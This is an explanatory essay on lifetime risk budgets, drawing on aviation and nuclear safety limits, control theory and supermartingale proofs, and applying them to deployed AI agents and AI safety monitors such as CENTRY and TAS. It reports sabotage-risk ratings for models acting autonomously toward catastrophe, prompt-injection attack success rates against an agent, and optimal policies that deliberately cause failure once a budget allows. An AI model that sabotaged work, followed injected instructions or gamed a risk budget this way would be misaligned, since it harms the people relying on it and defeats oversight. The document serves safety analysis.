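The regulators divided the total of one in 10 million among an assumed hundred conditions because it was impractical to analyse every hazard and show that the sum stayed below that total. If each of the hundred meets its limit, then by the union bound the probability that at least one occurs is no more than one in 10 million, even if the conditions are dependent. The limit is much less exact than it looks, because it was derived from a contemporary accident rate, a rough estimate and an assumed count. An aircraft with 300 such conditions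 could meet the limit for each one and still have three times the intended total risk.

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the expected number of failures over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. Multiplying the rate by those hours therefore gives the expected total. If a fleet flies 100 million hours, a catastrophic failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour has a 9.5% chance of occurring at least once. A hundred such conditions would cause an average of ten catastrophes. Yet the FAA also describes an acceptable catastrophic condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole life of the fleet.

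Meeting the numerical limit therefore does not ensure that the verbal standard is met, and the FAA does not rely on the number alone. It says that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Designers must also show that no single failure leads to catastrophe. The FAA has kept the old figures because aircraft built under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

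European regulators plan to apply the same limit to some electric air taxis, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Applying it to AI would require new assumptions at every stage. An agent that takes 1,000 risky actions an hour, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing each hour. If a thousand copies ran around the clock at that rate, they would average about nine failures a year.

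### One in 10,000 per reactor-year

A nuclear example starts more explicitly from the total. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, describes several proposals from around 1980 that used a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, wanted accidents as serious as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 to happen no more than once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. With 250 reactors, this limit would allow one accident every 40 years on average.

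General Atomic, a reactor company, linked the same rate to the projected lifetime of the entire US nuclear programme. It wanted designs to cope with any event that had an even chance of happening in that time, and it treated events with a rate of one in a million per reactor-year as 99% certain never to happen. These figures imply a programme of roughly 7,000 to 10,000 reactor-years, such as 200 reactors running for 40 years.

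In 1983 the NRC adopted an objective of limiting the chance of a large-scale core melt to one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. It left this figure out of its final policy statement in 1986 and aimed instead for reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would happen at any US plant. NRC staff still used the figure as a subsidiary objective when deciding whether existing plants needed safety improvements (NRC, 1997).

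Those two aims are quite different in size. If 100 reactors ran for 40 years and each had exactly a one in 10,000 chance of such an accident per year, the chance of at least one would be 33%. Tripling the number of reactors would raise it to 70%, even though every plant would still meet its objective.

### AI thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that developers of the most advanced AI models generally defined unacceptable systems by capability and did not seem to use risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. It doesn't specify a probability of harm, so it doesn't specify a period over which that probability would apply either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that capability thresholds are still the most common approach,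 and contrasts them with the aviation limit and with the British nuclear limits, which are stated per plant-year.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on how well they define the risk they will tolerate. Almost all scored below 10%, the highest score was Meta's 22%, and none combined the severity of a harm with its probability. xAI came closest to a numerical limit on misuse risk, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. This threshold defines how severe an unacceptable event is, but not how probable such an event is allowed to be over a given period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the acceptable level of risk as unresolved and notes that thresholds are especially hard to set for risks with wide effects on society.

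Anthropic's risk reports estimate likelihood in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models deployed as of summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In early 2026, Anthropic gave the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. That August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

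These ratings specify the models and the kind of harm, but not how long the models will run, how many copies will run, or the chance of harm across all the copies. The pilot report covers Claude Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the pilot report's conclusion also extends to future models within a specified scope. The August report covers evidence up to 15 July 2026, but its rating also applies to use after that date.

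The missing count matters most for harms that take only one action. Anthropic (2025) found strong reason not to expect harms that would require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but weaker reason not to expect harms from one-off actions. Every additional copy of the model and month of use adds opportunities for one-off actions.

Outsiders can calculate the maximum acceptable risk per chat if they know how many chats took place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an 11-month gap in the use of filters meant to block help with biological weapons. To keep the total risk from 133 million chats to 1%, the risk per chat would have to be at most about one in 13 billion. We can't tell from the count alone whether the actual risk was higher, because that depends on who the contractors were and what they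 asked.

### What a repeated "low" leaves open

Suppose a developer says that "low" means a 1% chance of catastrophe, and publishes the same rating for five years. The total risk depends on what the 1% covers. In the table, failures are independent across years, versions and copies.

| What the 1% covers | Chance of at least one catastrophe in five years |
|---|---|
| All copies over all five years | 1% |
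| All copies for one year | 4.9% |
| One model version, with a new version every four months | 14% |
| One copy for five years, with 1,000 copies running | Over 99.9% |

If each rating instead reflected the same doubt about one shared flaw, the total risk could stay near 1% in every row. Ten reports with a "low" rating would look the same in either case. A rating that applies to each model or copy can also stay the same as the fleet grows, without reflecting any added risk.

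Risks from different dangers also add up. The August report considers several types of risk separately, as the blogger Zvi describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If there were three risks of 1% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 3%.

A more useful statement would give the harm, the period, the largest permitted number of actions across all copies, and a limit on the total probability of the harm. For example, a developer might claim that the chance of irreparable data loss over the next year is at most 1%, across all copies and up to a billion deletions. Testing alone could not confirm this claim, but reviewers would know what the evidence had to support. Even a verbal rating can be hard to support. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately justify its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research and development.

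### Who bears the risk and who benefits

A company that uses a file-tidying agent saves money, while its customers may lose their records. A deployment can meet a limit on total risk whether that risk falls on one customer or on thousands, and even if none of them agreed to it.

Nuclear regulators address this partly by limiting the risk to each person. Under the NRC's 1986 goals, the average person within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A similar limit applies to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. The NRC's advisory committee pointed out that the cancer goal is also an individual limit, because it does not depend on how many people are affected. A plant beside a city can meet it as easily as a remote one, even though an accident there could harm far more people. The committee's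 1980 proposal had limited both individual risk and the total number of deaths. An AI deployment with many users would also need both limits, because total harm can grow with the number of users even when the risk to each person stays the same.

That proposal also allowed a larger total risk when the benefit was larger. It allowed at most ten delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity, with a goal of fewer than two. Pollution from a coal plant producing the same amount was estimated to cause 10 to 200 deaths. Scaling the limit this way makes sense when a new technology replaces a more dangerous one. If human clerks wrongly destroy one file in every 100,000 they delete and an agent destroys one in a million, using the agent cuts the expected losses by 90%, so a 63% chance that it wrongly destroys at least one file over a million deletions is a poor reason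 to keep the clerks.

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds relative to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers use inconsistent baselines when they measure it. If each model is compared only with the one before it, every release may add only a little risk while the total keeps rising. Greater benefits are a weak argument for a larger risk budget when a failure would harm people who do not share in those benefits, or would be so severe that no later benefit could make up for it.

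### One budget for successive models

Aviation in effect gives each new aircraft type its own risk allowance. The FAA's aim is that no catastrophic condition should be expected on any airliner the rule covers, but it certifies one type at a time, so each manufacturer has to make the case only for its own fleet and not for the combined risk of all fleets. General Atomic's approach avoided this gap by setting one total for a national programme.

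Giving each AI model its own risk allowance works badly because developers replace models so often. If a developer released a new version every two months and each had a 1% allowance, the 30 versions released over five years could carry a total risk of 26%. The same customers would be exposed throughout, and the developer could get a new allowance by renaming a model.

A single budget also has a drawback. If an old model has used most of it, a strict rule might block a safer replacement and leave the riskier model in service. A budget can avoid this problem if it covers a set period and counts the expected risk of whichever models run during it, because switching to a safer model then frees part of the budget for the remaining time. The length of the period still matters, because a 1% budget that restarts every five years allows a total risk of 9.6% over 50 years.

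## How can a lifetime risk budget be divided over time and across copies?

A developer can divide a lifetime risk budget among steps and copies in any way, as long as the shares total no more than the budget. Equal shares are the simplest choice, but unequal shares can allow more useful work for the same total risk. The most serious mistake is to renew the budget by accident. A planner whose 1% risk budget resets every day can reach a total risk of 63% in 100 days. Two methods from 2026 apply such budgets to AI systems, but neither by itself limits the chance of harm over a whole deployment.

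### Equal and shrinking shares

Engineers call the division of a risk budget *risk allocation*. Let Δ be the budget and let δ₁, δ₂, … be limits on the hazard at each step. The chance that the first failure happens at step t is at most δₜ, so by the union bound

P(at least one failure) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + ⋯ ≤ Δ.

As before, the failures don't have to be independent, so flaws that copies share can't push the total risk above the budget.

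If a lifetime risk budget Δ is divided equally across N copies that take T steps each, the limit for each step is Δ/(NT). With a 1% budget and a million deletions across all copies, the limit is one in 100 million per deletion.

Equal shares require a known number of steps. For a run with no fixed end, the shares have to shrink fast enough that their infinite sum stays within the budget. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ⋯ = π²/6, one suitable choice is

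δₜ = 6Δ/(π²t²).

The table compares the two rules for a budget of 1%.

| Step | Limit with equal shares of a million-step run | Limit with shrinking shares and no fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 780 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The shrinking shares use up 94% of the budget in the first ten steps. By the millionth step, the limit is about 1.6 million times stricter than under equal shares.

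A developer can tighten the limit less sharply by dividing the run into stages, with half the budget for the first million steps, a quarter for the next ten million, an eighth for the next hundred million, and so on. The limit at the millionth step is then 5 × 10⁻⁹, still half the equal share. But no rule can keep the limit above a fixed positive level forever, because infinitely many shares of that size would exceed any budget. A developer who knows roughly how long a deployment will last therefore gains a lot by committing to an end date.

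### Limits on each moment and on the whole mission

Control engineers, who design the systems that steer vehicles and machines, have studied this problem. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) compares two kinds of limit. A *stage-wise* constraint limits the probability that a vehicle is somewhere unsafe at a given moment, while a *mission-wide* constraint limits the probability that this ever happens during the mission.

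Stage-wise constraints are easier to compute with, so an engineer might try to use them to meet a mission-wide target. If the whole mission of N moments must be safe with probability S, the union bound requires each moment to be safe with probability at least

s = (N − 1)/N + S/N.

For a 99% chance of staying safe over 10,000 moments, each moment must be safe with probability s = 99.9999%. Wang and Gros point out that on long missions s gets so close to 1 that the limit practically bans any risk. Eliminating all risk may be impossible. If wind gusts have no maximum strength, for example, no flight path is completely safe.

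Much of this strictness is unnecessary because stage-wise limits can count the same failure many times. Suppose 1% of flights drift into a restricted zone and each stays there for 50 moments. The probabilities of being in the zone at each moment add up to 50%, although only 1% of flights fail.

Double counting can make the more dangerous of two policies look safer. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, give an example with three moments. One policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first moment and then staying unsafe. The other has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last moment. The union bound adds the chances of being unsafe at each moment, which gives 30% for the first policy and 20% for the second, so the second looks safer although it is twice as likely to fail.

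Limits on the hazard avoid this problem, because the hazard at a step is the chance of failure among runs that have not failed yet. If a million steps share a 1% budget equally and each step's hazard is at its limit, the total risk is 0.995%, so the union bound leaves almost none of the budget unused. More goes unused when the actual hazard at a step is well below its limit.

Mission-wide limits are not always available. Schmid and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the chance of staying safe forever is zero, which helps explain why engineers often limit the risk at each stage for systems that run indefinitely. The terminology can also mislead. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) avoids the common term "joint chance constraint" because engineers use it for a single moment, a whole mission, and a planning window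 shorter than the mission. A claim of "99% joint safety" may therefore cover much less than a whole deployment.

### Moving risk to where it is most useful

*Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) proposed a method for improving on equal shares. Ayton and Levine (2016) introduce it in an MIT course handout with the example of a race car that must reach the finish line without hitting a wall. On a wide straight, the car stays far from the walls anyway and leaves most of its share of the risk unused. At a tight corner, a little more risk would allow a shorter path.

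The method works as follows:

1. Divide the budget, for example equally, and find the fastest route that respects the shares.
2. Identify the moments at which the limit is holding the car back.
3. Take some of the unused risk from the other moments and give it to those.
4. Find the fastest route again, and repeat until the time stops improving.

*Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) explains that alternating between setting the risk shares and planning helps because the planning problem is easy to solve once the shares are fixed.

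*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares this method with equal shares in a simulation with a total budget of 3%. The true failure probability was far below 3% with equal shares and very close to 3% with the iterative method, so the improvement comes from taking more risk. That is acceptable if a 3% risk is acceptable and the estimates are right. But if the true hazards are 50% higher than estimated, a plan that uses the whole budget has a risk of about 4.5%, while a plan with equal shares and plenty of unused risk may still be within the limit.

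This matters more for AI agents than for race cars. Engineers can model how a car skids, but nobody can predict equally well when a language model will misread an instruction. A developer might reasonably allocate less risk to deletions that have verified backups, because the backups are good evidence that the hazard there is low. Giving the freed risk to deletions whose hazard is only a guess is harder to justify.

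### Renewing the budget by accident

Most planners revise their plans as they go. Suppose the file-tidying agent makes a new plan every morning, and no plan may carry more than a 1% chance of irreparable loss. If each plan puts all its risk into the first day, the agent can take a 1% risk every day while every plan obeys the rule. The cumulative chance of irreparable loss can then reach 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, after 100 days and 95% after 300.

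Spreading the risk within each plan reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the job lasts 100 days and every morning the planner divides a fresh 1% equally among the remaining days, it allows a risk of 1%/100 on the first day, 1%/99 on the second, and a full 1% on the last. These add up to 5.2%, and the chance of at least one failure can reach 5.1%, about five times the intended limit.

A planner makes the same mistake if it restores risk to the budget after a safe day. Suppose it allots a 1% risk of failure to Monday, nothing goes wrong, and it makes that 1% available again for Tuesday. A run reaches Tuesday only if Monday was safe, so the planner always restores the 1% and the budget never shrinks. Restoring risk is justified only when the agent did not take it, for example because it cancelled a planned deletion.

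### Carrying the remaining budget forward

The simplest remedy is to keep an account. If Bₜ is the budget left before step t, the planner chooses a limit δₜ no larger than Bₜ and then subtracts it:

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − δₜ.

The planner can choose each step's limit, δₜ, based on everything that has happened so far. The chance that the first failure happens at step t is at most the average of δₜ over all possible runs. The lifetime failure probability is therefore at most the average of δ₁ + δ₂ + ⋯, which is at most Δ because the sum stays within Δ in every run.

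An account like this leaves out how good or bad luck has changed the remaining risk. Suppose a plan starts with a 1% chance of failure. In 5% of runs, a backup server breaks down and the remaining risk rises to 10%. In the other 95%, the remaining risk drops to about 0.53%. The average across all runs is still 1%. Wang and Gros prove that, in general, the probability of completing the mission safely stays the same on average as the mission goes on, if runs that have already failed count as zero.

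This average explains why a planner should not aim for the original 1% each time it replans. If it raised the remaining risk back to 1% in the lucky runs, the overall risk would rise to 1.45%. In the unlucky runs, it might find no plan with a risk as low as 1% and so have no action to take next.

Wang and Gros instead compare each new plan with the old one. From the current situation, the new plan must have at least γ times the old plan's probability of finishing safely, where γ is at most 1. If the first plan succeeds with probability S₀, the whole sequence of revised plans succeeds with probability at least

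S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × ⋯.

The planner can always satisfy this rule by keeping the old plan. If the first plan has a 99.5% chance of success and the target is 99%, each of 99 later revisions can lower the probability of success by about 0.005% of its current value.

The rule requires the planner to calculate the old plan's chance of success from the current state. Wang and Gros show how to use sampling to do this for systems with simple linear dynamics and a fixed end. They leave missions longer than the planning window to future work, so the method does not yet cover an agent with an open-ended job.

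### Policies that fail on purpose

A mission-wide limit also complicates the search for the best policy. The standard technique, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every possible state. It requires the state to include everything relevant to the decision. But under a mission-wide limit, whether an action is acceptable also depends on the risk of the rest of the mission. Wang and Gros (2022) solve this by adding a mathematical function to the state, which makes the calculation much harder.

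Schmid and colleagues found that it is enough to track one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the run has already failed. Their method applies a one-time penalty for the first failure and adjusts the penalty until the chance of failure matches the limit.

Policies that minimize average cost within a lifetime risk budget have been described as potentially "controversial". Once a run has failed, further violations don't use up any more of the budget, so the policy only minimizes cost. In one simulation, a vehicle had to stay out of a restricted area with 90% probability. If it strayed into the area, the optimal policy drove on through it. A comparison policy based on the union bound left as quickly as possible, because it incurred a penalty for every moment inside. The optimal policy's average cost was 7,260, compared with 7,580 for the union-bound policy.

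A policy may also cause a failure when staying safe would greatly reduce its reward. In a simulated fishery, the aim was to catch as many fish as possible over 100 periods while keeping the stock above a critical level with 75% probability. When the stock was already in danger, the optimal policy was to try to catch whatever was left. The union-bound policy avoided a collapse until near the end, then deliberately caused one when few penalties remained. The optimal policy caught 130 units on average, and the union-bound policy caught 122.

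The best policy can be to choose at random, at the start, between a safer and a riskier way of acting. In the extreme case, an agent that is perfectly careful in 99% of deployments and reckless in the other 1% satisfies a 1% limit on lifetime risk.

Schmid and colleagues say their formulation suits tasks that reset and repeat many times, and in which safety no longer matters after the first failure. An agent that looks after a company's only customer records meets neither condition, because the company can't reset the job and losing all its records is worse than losing one. A developer can limit the hazard at every step as well as the total, which rules out a reckless run, and can stop the agent after its first failure so that the damage does not grow.

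### Copies with unequal tasks

Risk allocation works the same way across copies. Suppose a company has 100 office copies of the file-tidying agent, which make 10,000 deletions each, and 10 archive copies, which make 100,000 each. Each group makes a million deletions in total, and the company accepts a 1% chance of any irreparable loss.

The company can reduce the hazard of a deletion by paying for more checks. Suppose that halving the hazard doubles the cost of checking, and that an archive deletion costs nine times as much to check as an office deletion with the same hazard. The table compares three ways to divide the budget.

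| Rule | Limit per office deletion | Limit per archive deletion | Total cost of checks (lowest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per copy | 1 in 110 million | 1 in 1.1 billion | 6.3 |
| Equal share per deletion | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 200 million | 1.25 |
| Lowest total cost | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 133 million | 1 |

Giving each copy an equal share is expensive because it sets the strictest limit for the deletions that are hardest to check. At the lowest total cost, a small increase in permitted risk would save the same amount in either group, so moving risk between them would save nothing. Under these assumptions, the best limit is proportional to the square root of the cost of checking, so it is three times as high in the archives.

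The choice of rule matters less when extra safety requires little extra checking. If the amount of checking grew only with the logarithm of the required safety, as with the voting system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, giving each copy an equal share would require only about 10% more checking than the most efficient division.

The cheapest division may be unfair because it puts three-quarters of the risk on the archives. Each archive copy has a 0.075% chance of an irreparable loss, compared with 0.0025% for each office copy. If the archives belong to ten different customers, the company may need a limit for each customer as well as one for the total.

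A central planner can find the division that gives the best overall performance only if it knows how each copy's performance depends on its share of the risk. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, propose a market that doesn't require agents to reveal their plans. Each agent works out how much risk it would use at a given price, and the price rises or falls until total demand matches the budget. But if agents understate their own hazards, the market will allow too much risk even if it divides the budget efficiently.

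### New copies, shared accounts and empty budgets

A company that expects to add copies has to hold back part of the budget for them. If 1,000 copies share 0.8% and the other 0.2% is a reserve, the reserve can support 250 more copies with the same share each. If the company instead adds 1,000 copies halfway through the deployment, it might have 0.4% unused plus the 0.2% reserve, for a total of 0.6% across 2,000 copies. Each copy then has 0.0003% for the rest of the deployment rather than 0.0004%, so the limit per deletion has to fall by a quarter.

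The company also has to decide where to keep the accounts. With a central account, every copy requests permission before a risky step, and the account subtracts the risk before the step begins. If the risk were subtracted afterwards, two copies could both see the last 0.001% and both use it. A central account lets any copy use whatever risk is left, but it delays each risky step, and if it goes offline, all the copies have to stop taking risky steps.

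With local accounts, each copy receives a fixed share and needs no further permission to use it. The total stays within the budget, but copies can't use each other's leftover risk. If half the copies finish after using half their shares, a quarter of the budget remains unused. As a compromise, copies can draw small amounts from a central account and return what they don't use.

An operator who duplicates a running software copy may also duplicate its local account, so that each copy can use the full share. This is another way to renew a budget by accident, and it can happen thousands of times in a minute. To prevent it, the central account has to give each new copy its own share and reject requests from copies it has no record of.

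When the budget runs out, the agent has to stop taking steps that could cause an irreparable failure. It can still list folders or move files to storage that keeps old versions. Asking a person to approve each deletion may lower the hazard, but people make mistakes too, and that risk counts against the budget if it covers the whole deployment. Stopping can be dangerous, for example if the agent is halfway through moving a database, so part of the budget should be set aside for an orderly shutdown.

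The account records the risk that the agent was allowed to take, which may be much higher than the risk it actually took, so a budget can run out without anything having gone wrong. Managers may then want to grant another 1%. That can be reasonable, but they should treat it as a decision to accept a total risk of up to 2%, and the people who approved the first budget should make that decision.

### Equal shares in CENTRY

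*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) applies a risk budget to deployed AI systems. It proposes a monitor that observes an AI system's inputs and outputs, estimates how much risk comes from the system's data, hardware and model, and restricts the system when the estimates rise. The data, hardware and model each have a maximum permitted risk.

The developer also chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance that any component will exceed its maximum during the next T steps. In the simplest version, each component gets an equal share of δ at each step:

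δ/(3T).

If the total risk budget δ is 1% and there are 1,000 steps, an equal share allows each of the three components about a one in 300,000 chance of exceeding its maximum at each step. If every component stays within its share at every step, then by the union bound there is at least a 99% chance that all three stay below their maximums throughout. Banerjee and Raju call equal shares easy to use but not necessarily efficient.

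The result depends on two conditions. First, the monitor's estimates must be well calibrated, meaning that the true chance of exceeding a maximum can be higher than the estimate only by a known margin, and that margin must fit within the share. In this example, the estimates can be too low by at most one in 300,000. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a violation rate is that low would take about 900,000 independent test steps without a violation. Second, the monitor must always have a permitted intervention that brings the estimated chance below the limit. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that neither condition holds automatically in real deployments.

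CENTRY's guarantee also differs from a limit on the lifetime failure probability. The paper defines risk as the expected amount of harm, so the 1% is the chance that expected harm becomes too high. An accident can still happen while expected harm is acceptably low. The guarantee also covers only the next T steps. An operator who allows a new 1% chance every 1,000 steps could reach a 63% chance of at least one violation after 100,000 steps.

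### A shared budget for an agent's workflow

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, built and tested TAS, a system that gives AI agents a budget of 20 points for each workflow. A workflow is one task, from the user's request to the final output. Each step uses up points according to how dangerous it looks, so a risky step early on leaves fewer points for later steps.

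A set of rules and a language model score each step. Under the rules, the base score ranges from 0.5 points for a low-risk step to 12 for a critical one. It is multiplied by 0.8 if the step only reads information and by 2.2 if the step is irreversible, and it rises further for private data and outside recipients. Under the rules alone, a typical deletion would use about 13 points (6 for a high-risk step, times 2.2), so the file-tidying agent could make only one deletion per workflow.

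Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and scores them all. It then takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%, with the most weight on the very worst, and compares the result with the remaining budget. If the result is lower than or equal to the budget, the step goes ahead, but if they are equal, the workflow ends after that step. If the result is higher, TAS rejects the step and has the agent try another. After repeated rejections, for instance three, it gives a safe standard response and ends the workflow.

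Pan and colleagues tested TAS against prompt injection, in which an attacker adds malicious instructions to an agent's input. For an agent based on GPT-5.2, direct attacks succeeded 70% of the time without any defence and 48% with TAS. The rate was 81% when the researchers removed only the shared budget from TAS, so the budget accounts for much of the benefit. The agent used 2.3 times as much computation with TAS as it did undefended.

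TAS relies on its scores to rank dangers correctly, so the researchers tested it with 10% of the scores altered at random. The average success rate of direct attacks rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%, but performance on tasks without an attack fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors are a fairly mild test, because a scorer that consistently underrates one kind of dangerous action would let it through every time. On another benchmark, with GPT-4o, TAS wrongly flagged 37% of harmless cases and missed 4% of risky ones.

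The 200 samples also limit how rare a danger TAS can detect. If an action has a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous output, there is only a 2% chance that any of the samples will contain one. A lifetime budget of 1% over a million steps allows an average risk of about one in 100 million per step, which is 10,000 times smaller than the risk in this example.

The points are not probabilities, so a budget of 20 does not correspond to any particular chance of failure. To link the budget to a probability, a developer would have to measure how often workflows that stay within it still cause harm. Each workflow also starts with a new 20 points, so any risk that remains after the check accumulates across workflows.

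## Can one proof bound the chance of ever failing?

For some systems, a single proof can put an upper bound on the probability of ever failing, however long the system runs, without dividing a failure budget among the steps. The proof gives each state a danger score that never rises on average from one step to the next. But it needs a correct model of the system and its surroundings, and it cannot work if every state carries at least some fixed chance of failure. Few AI agents in open environments are likely to meet both conditions.

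### A gambler who cannot borrow

A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never higher than its current value. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares it to a gambler's fortune over time in an unfair game. The gambler may choose each stake based on earlier results and may win often, but the expected fortune after the next bet is never higher than the current fortune.

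Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and cannot borrow, so the fortune never drops below zero. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on how likely such a gambler is ever to become rich. If a non-negative supermartingale M starts at M₀, then for any level a above zero,

P(M ever reaches a) ≤ M₀/a.

The chance of ever holding $1,000 is therefore at most 0.1%, whether the gambler makes a hundred bets or plays forever.

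Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, give a short proof, which works by stopping the game:

1. Let the gambler stop betting on first reaching a. The fortune then stays constant, so it still never rises on average.
2. After m bets, the average fortune is therefore at most M₀.
3. A gambler who has reached a by then holds at least a, and any other gambler holds at least zero. The average fortune is therefore at least a × P(reaching a within m bets).
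4. It follows that P(reaching a within m bets) is at most M₀/a. This limit does not depend on m, so it holds for the infinite game too.

Without the stopping rule, the argument would only limit the chance of holding $1,000 at one given moment. Adding up these limits over many moments would repeatedly count a gambler who stays rich, and adding up stage-wise limits overcounts failures in the same way.

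The ban on borrowing is essential. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that the stopping argument needs extra conditions if the quantity can become negative. For example, a gambler with $1 and unlimited credit can bet $1 on a fair coin toss and double the stake after every loss. The first win recovers all the losses plus $1, so the gambler is certain to reach $2 eventually. Without borrowing, Ville's inequality limits the chance of reaching $2 to at most 50%.

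### From a fortune to a danger score

A safety certificate replaces the gambler's fortune with a function B of the system's state. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

If the analyst treats the run as over at the first failure, B is a non-negative supermartingale, and failing means reaching 1. Ville's inequality then gives

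P(ever failing) ≤ B(starting state).

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) proves this result for systems that a neural network controls. The analyst checks what one step can do from each state and doesn't have to simulate a long run. Kushner's *Stochastic stability and control* (1967) showed that this check is necessary only in states where B is below the level in question, which is 1 here.

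Suppose a company keeps spare copies of an archive. Each day it gains a copy with probability 2/3 or loses one with probability 1/3, and if it ever has no copies, the data are gone. For x copies, let B(x) = (1/2)^x. This equals 1 when no copies are left, and its expected value after the next day is

(2/3)(1/2)^(x+1) + (1/3)(1/2)^(x−1) = (1/2)^x,

which is the same as today's value. An archive that starts with 10 copies therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance, or about 0.1%, of ever being lost. With 20 copies the limit is about one in a million.

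These limits are also the exact probabilities because the score stays the same on average and eventually shrinks to zero, which is the condition given in *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020). The risk does not add up to certainty because the archive becomes safer with age. After 300 days it has about 110 copies on average, and losing them all would take a very unlikely run of bad days.

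The bound is usually higher than the true risk, and a better choice of B can lower it. Kushner's 1974 paper considers a control system whose error x is multiplied by a random factor at each step. If the average of the factor's s-th power is at most 1, |x|^s is a supermartingale, and the chance that the error ever reaches a limit λ is at most (|x₀|/λ)^s. For the same system with an initial error of a tenth of the limit, s = 1 gives a bound of 10% and s = 3 gives 0.1%, provided the average cube of the factor is at most 1.

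Showing that failure is likely requires a different function, and *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* also has a theorem that gives an upper bound on the probability of staying safe.

The tightest certificate is the true probability of ever failing from each state. It equals 1 once the system has failed, and it stays the same on average during the run, as Wang and Gros found for missions of fixed length. But calculating exact probabilities generally takes a great deal of computation, according to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), so engineers look for a simpler function that lies above them.

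### Allowing a small rise at each step

Many systems cannot meet the condition that B never rises on average. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) calls the condition overly restrictive. Suppose the company has room for only 20 copies. When storage is full, a good day adds nothing but a bad day still removes a copy, so the expected value of B rises by a third of (1/2)^20, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷.

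A weaker certificate allows the expected value to rise by up to c at each step. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses it to show that

P(failing within T steps) ≤ B(starting state) + cT.

To see why, add c to the score in advance for every step still to come. The sum B + c(T − t) starts at B(starting state) + cT, never rises on average, and is at least 1 whenever the system fails, so Ville's inequality applies to it. With a starting value of 0.001 and c = 10⁻⁹, the bound grows as follows:

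| Steps (T) | Bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.101 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.001 (no information) |

The term cT grows like the union bound for a hazard of c per step, so this certificate usefully bounds the chance of failure only if the deployment has an end date. For the archive that starts with 10 copies and has room for 20, the bound is about 0.2% over ten years and reaches 100% after roughly 3.1 million days (about 8,500 years).

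A better bound is sometimes possible for a system whose danger rises and falls in a regular cycle. Suppose the file-tidying agent makes nine deletions a day and then runs a backup, so that the score rises slowly during the day and drops at night. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) covers *k-inductive* certificates, which allow the score to rise by a small amount, up to c, at a single step as long as it does not rise on average over k steps. The analyst can then split the steps into k separate games, each made up of every k-th step, apply Ville's inequality to each game, and add the results. The total is at most k × B(starting state) + ck(k − 1)/2. With k = 10 and the figures from the table, the chance of ever failing is at most about 1%, however long the agent runs.

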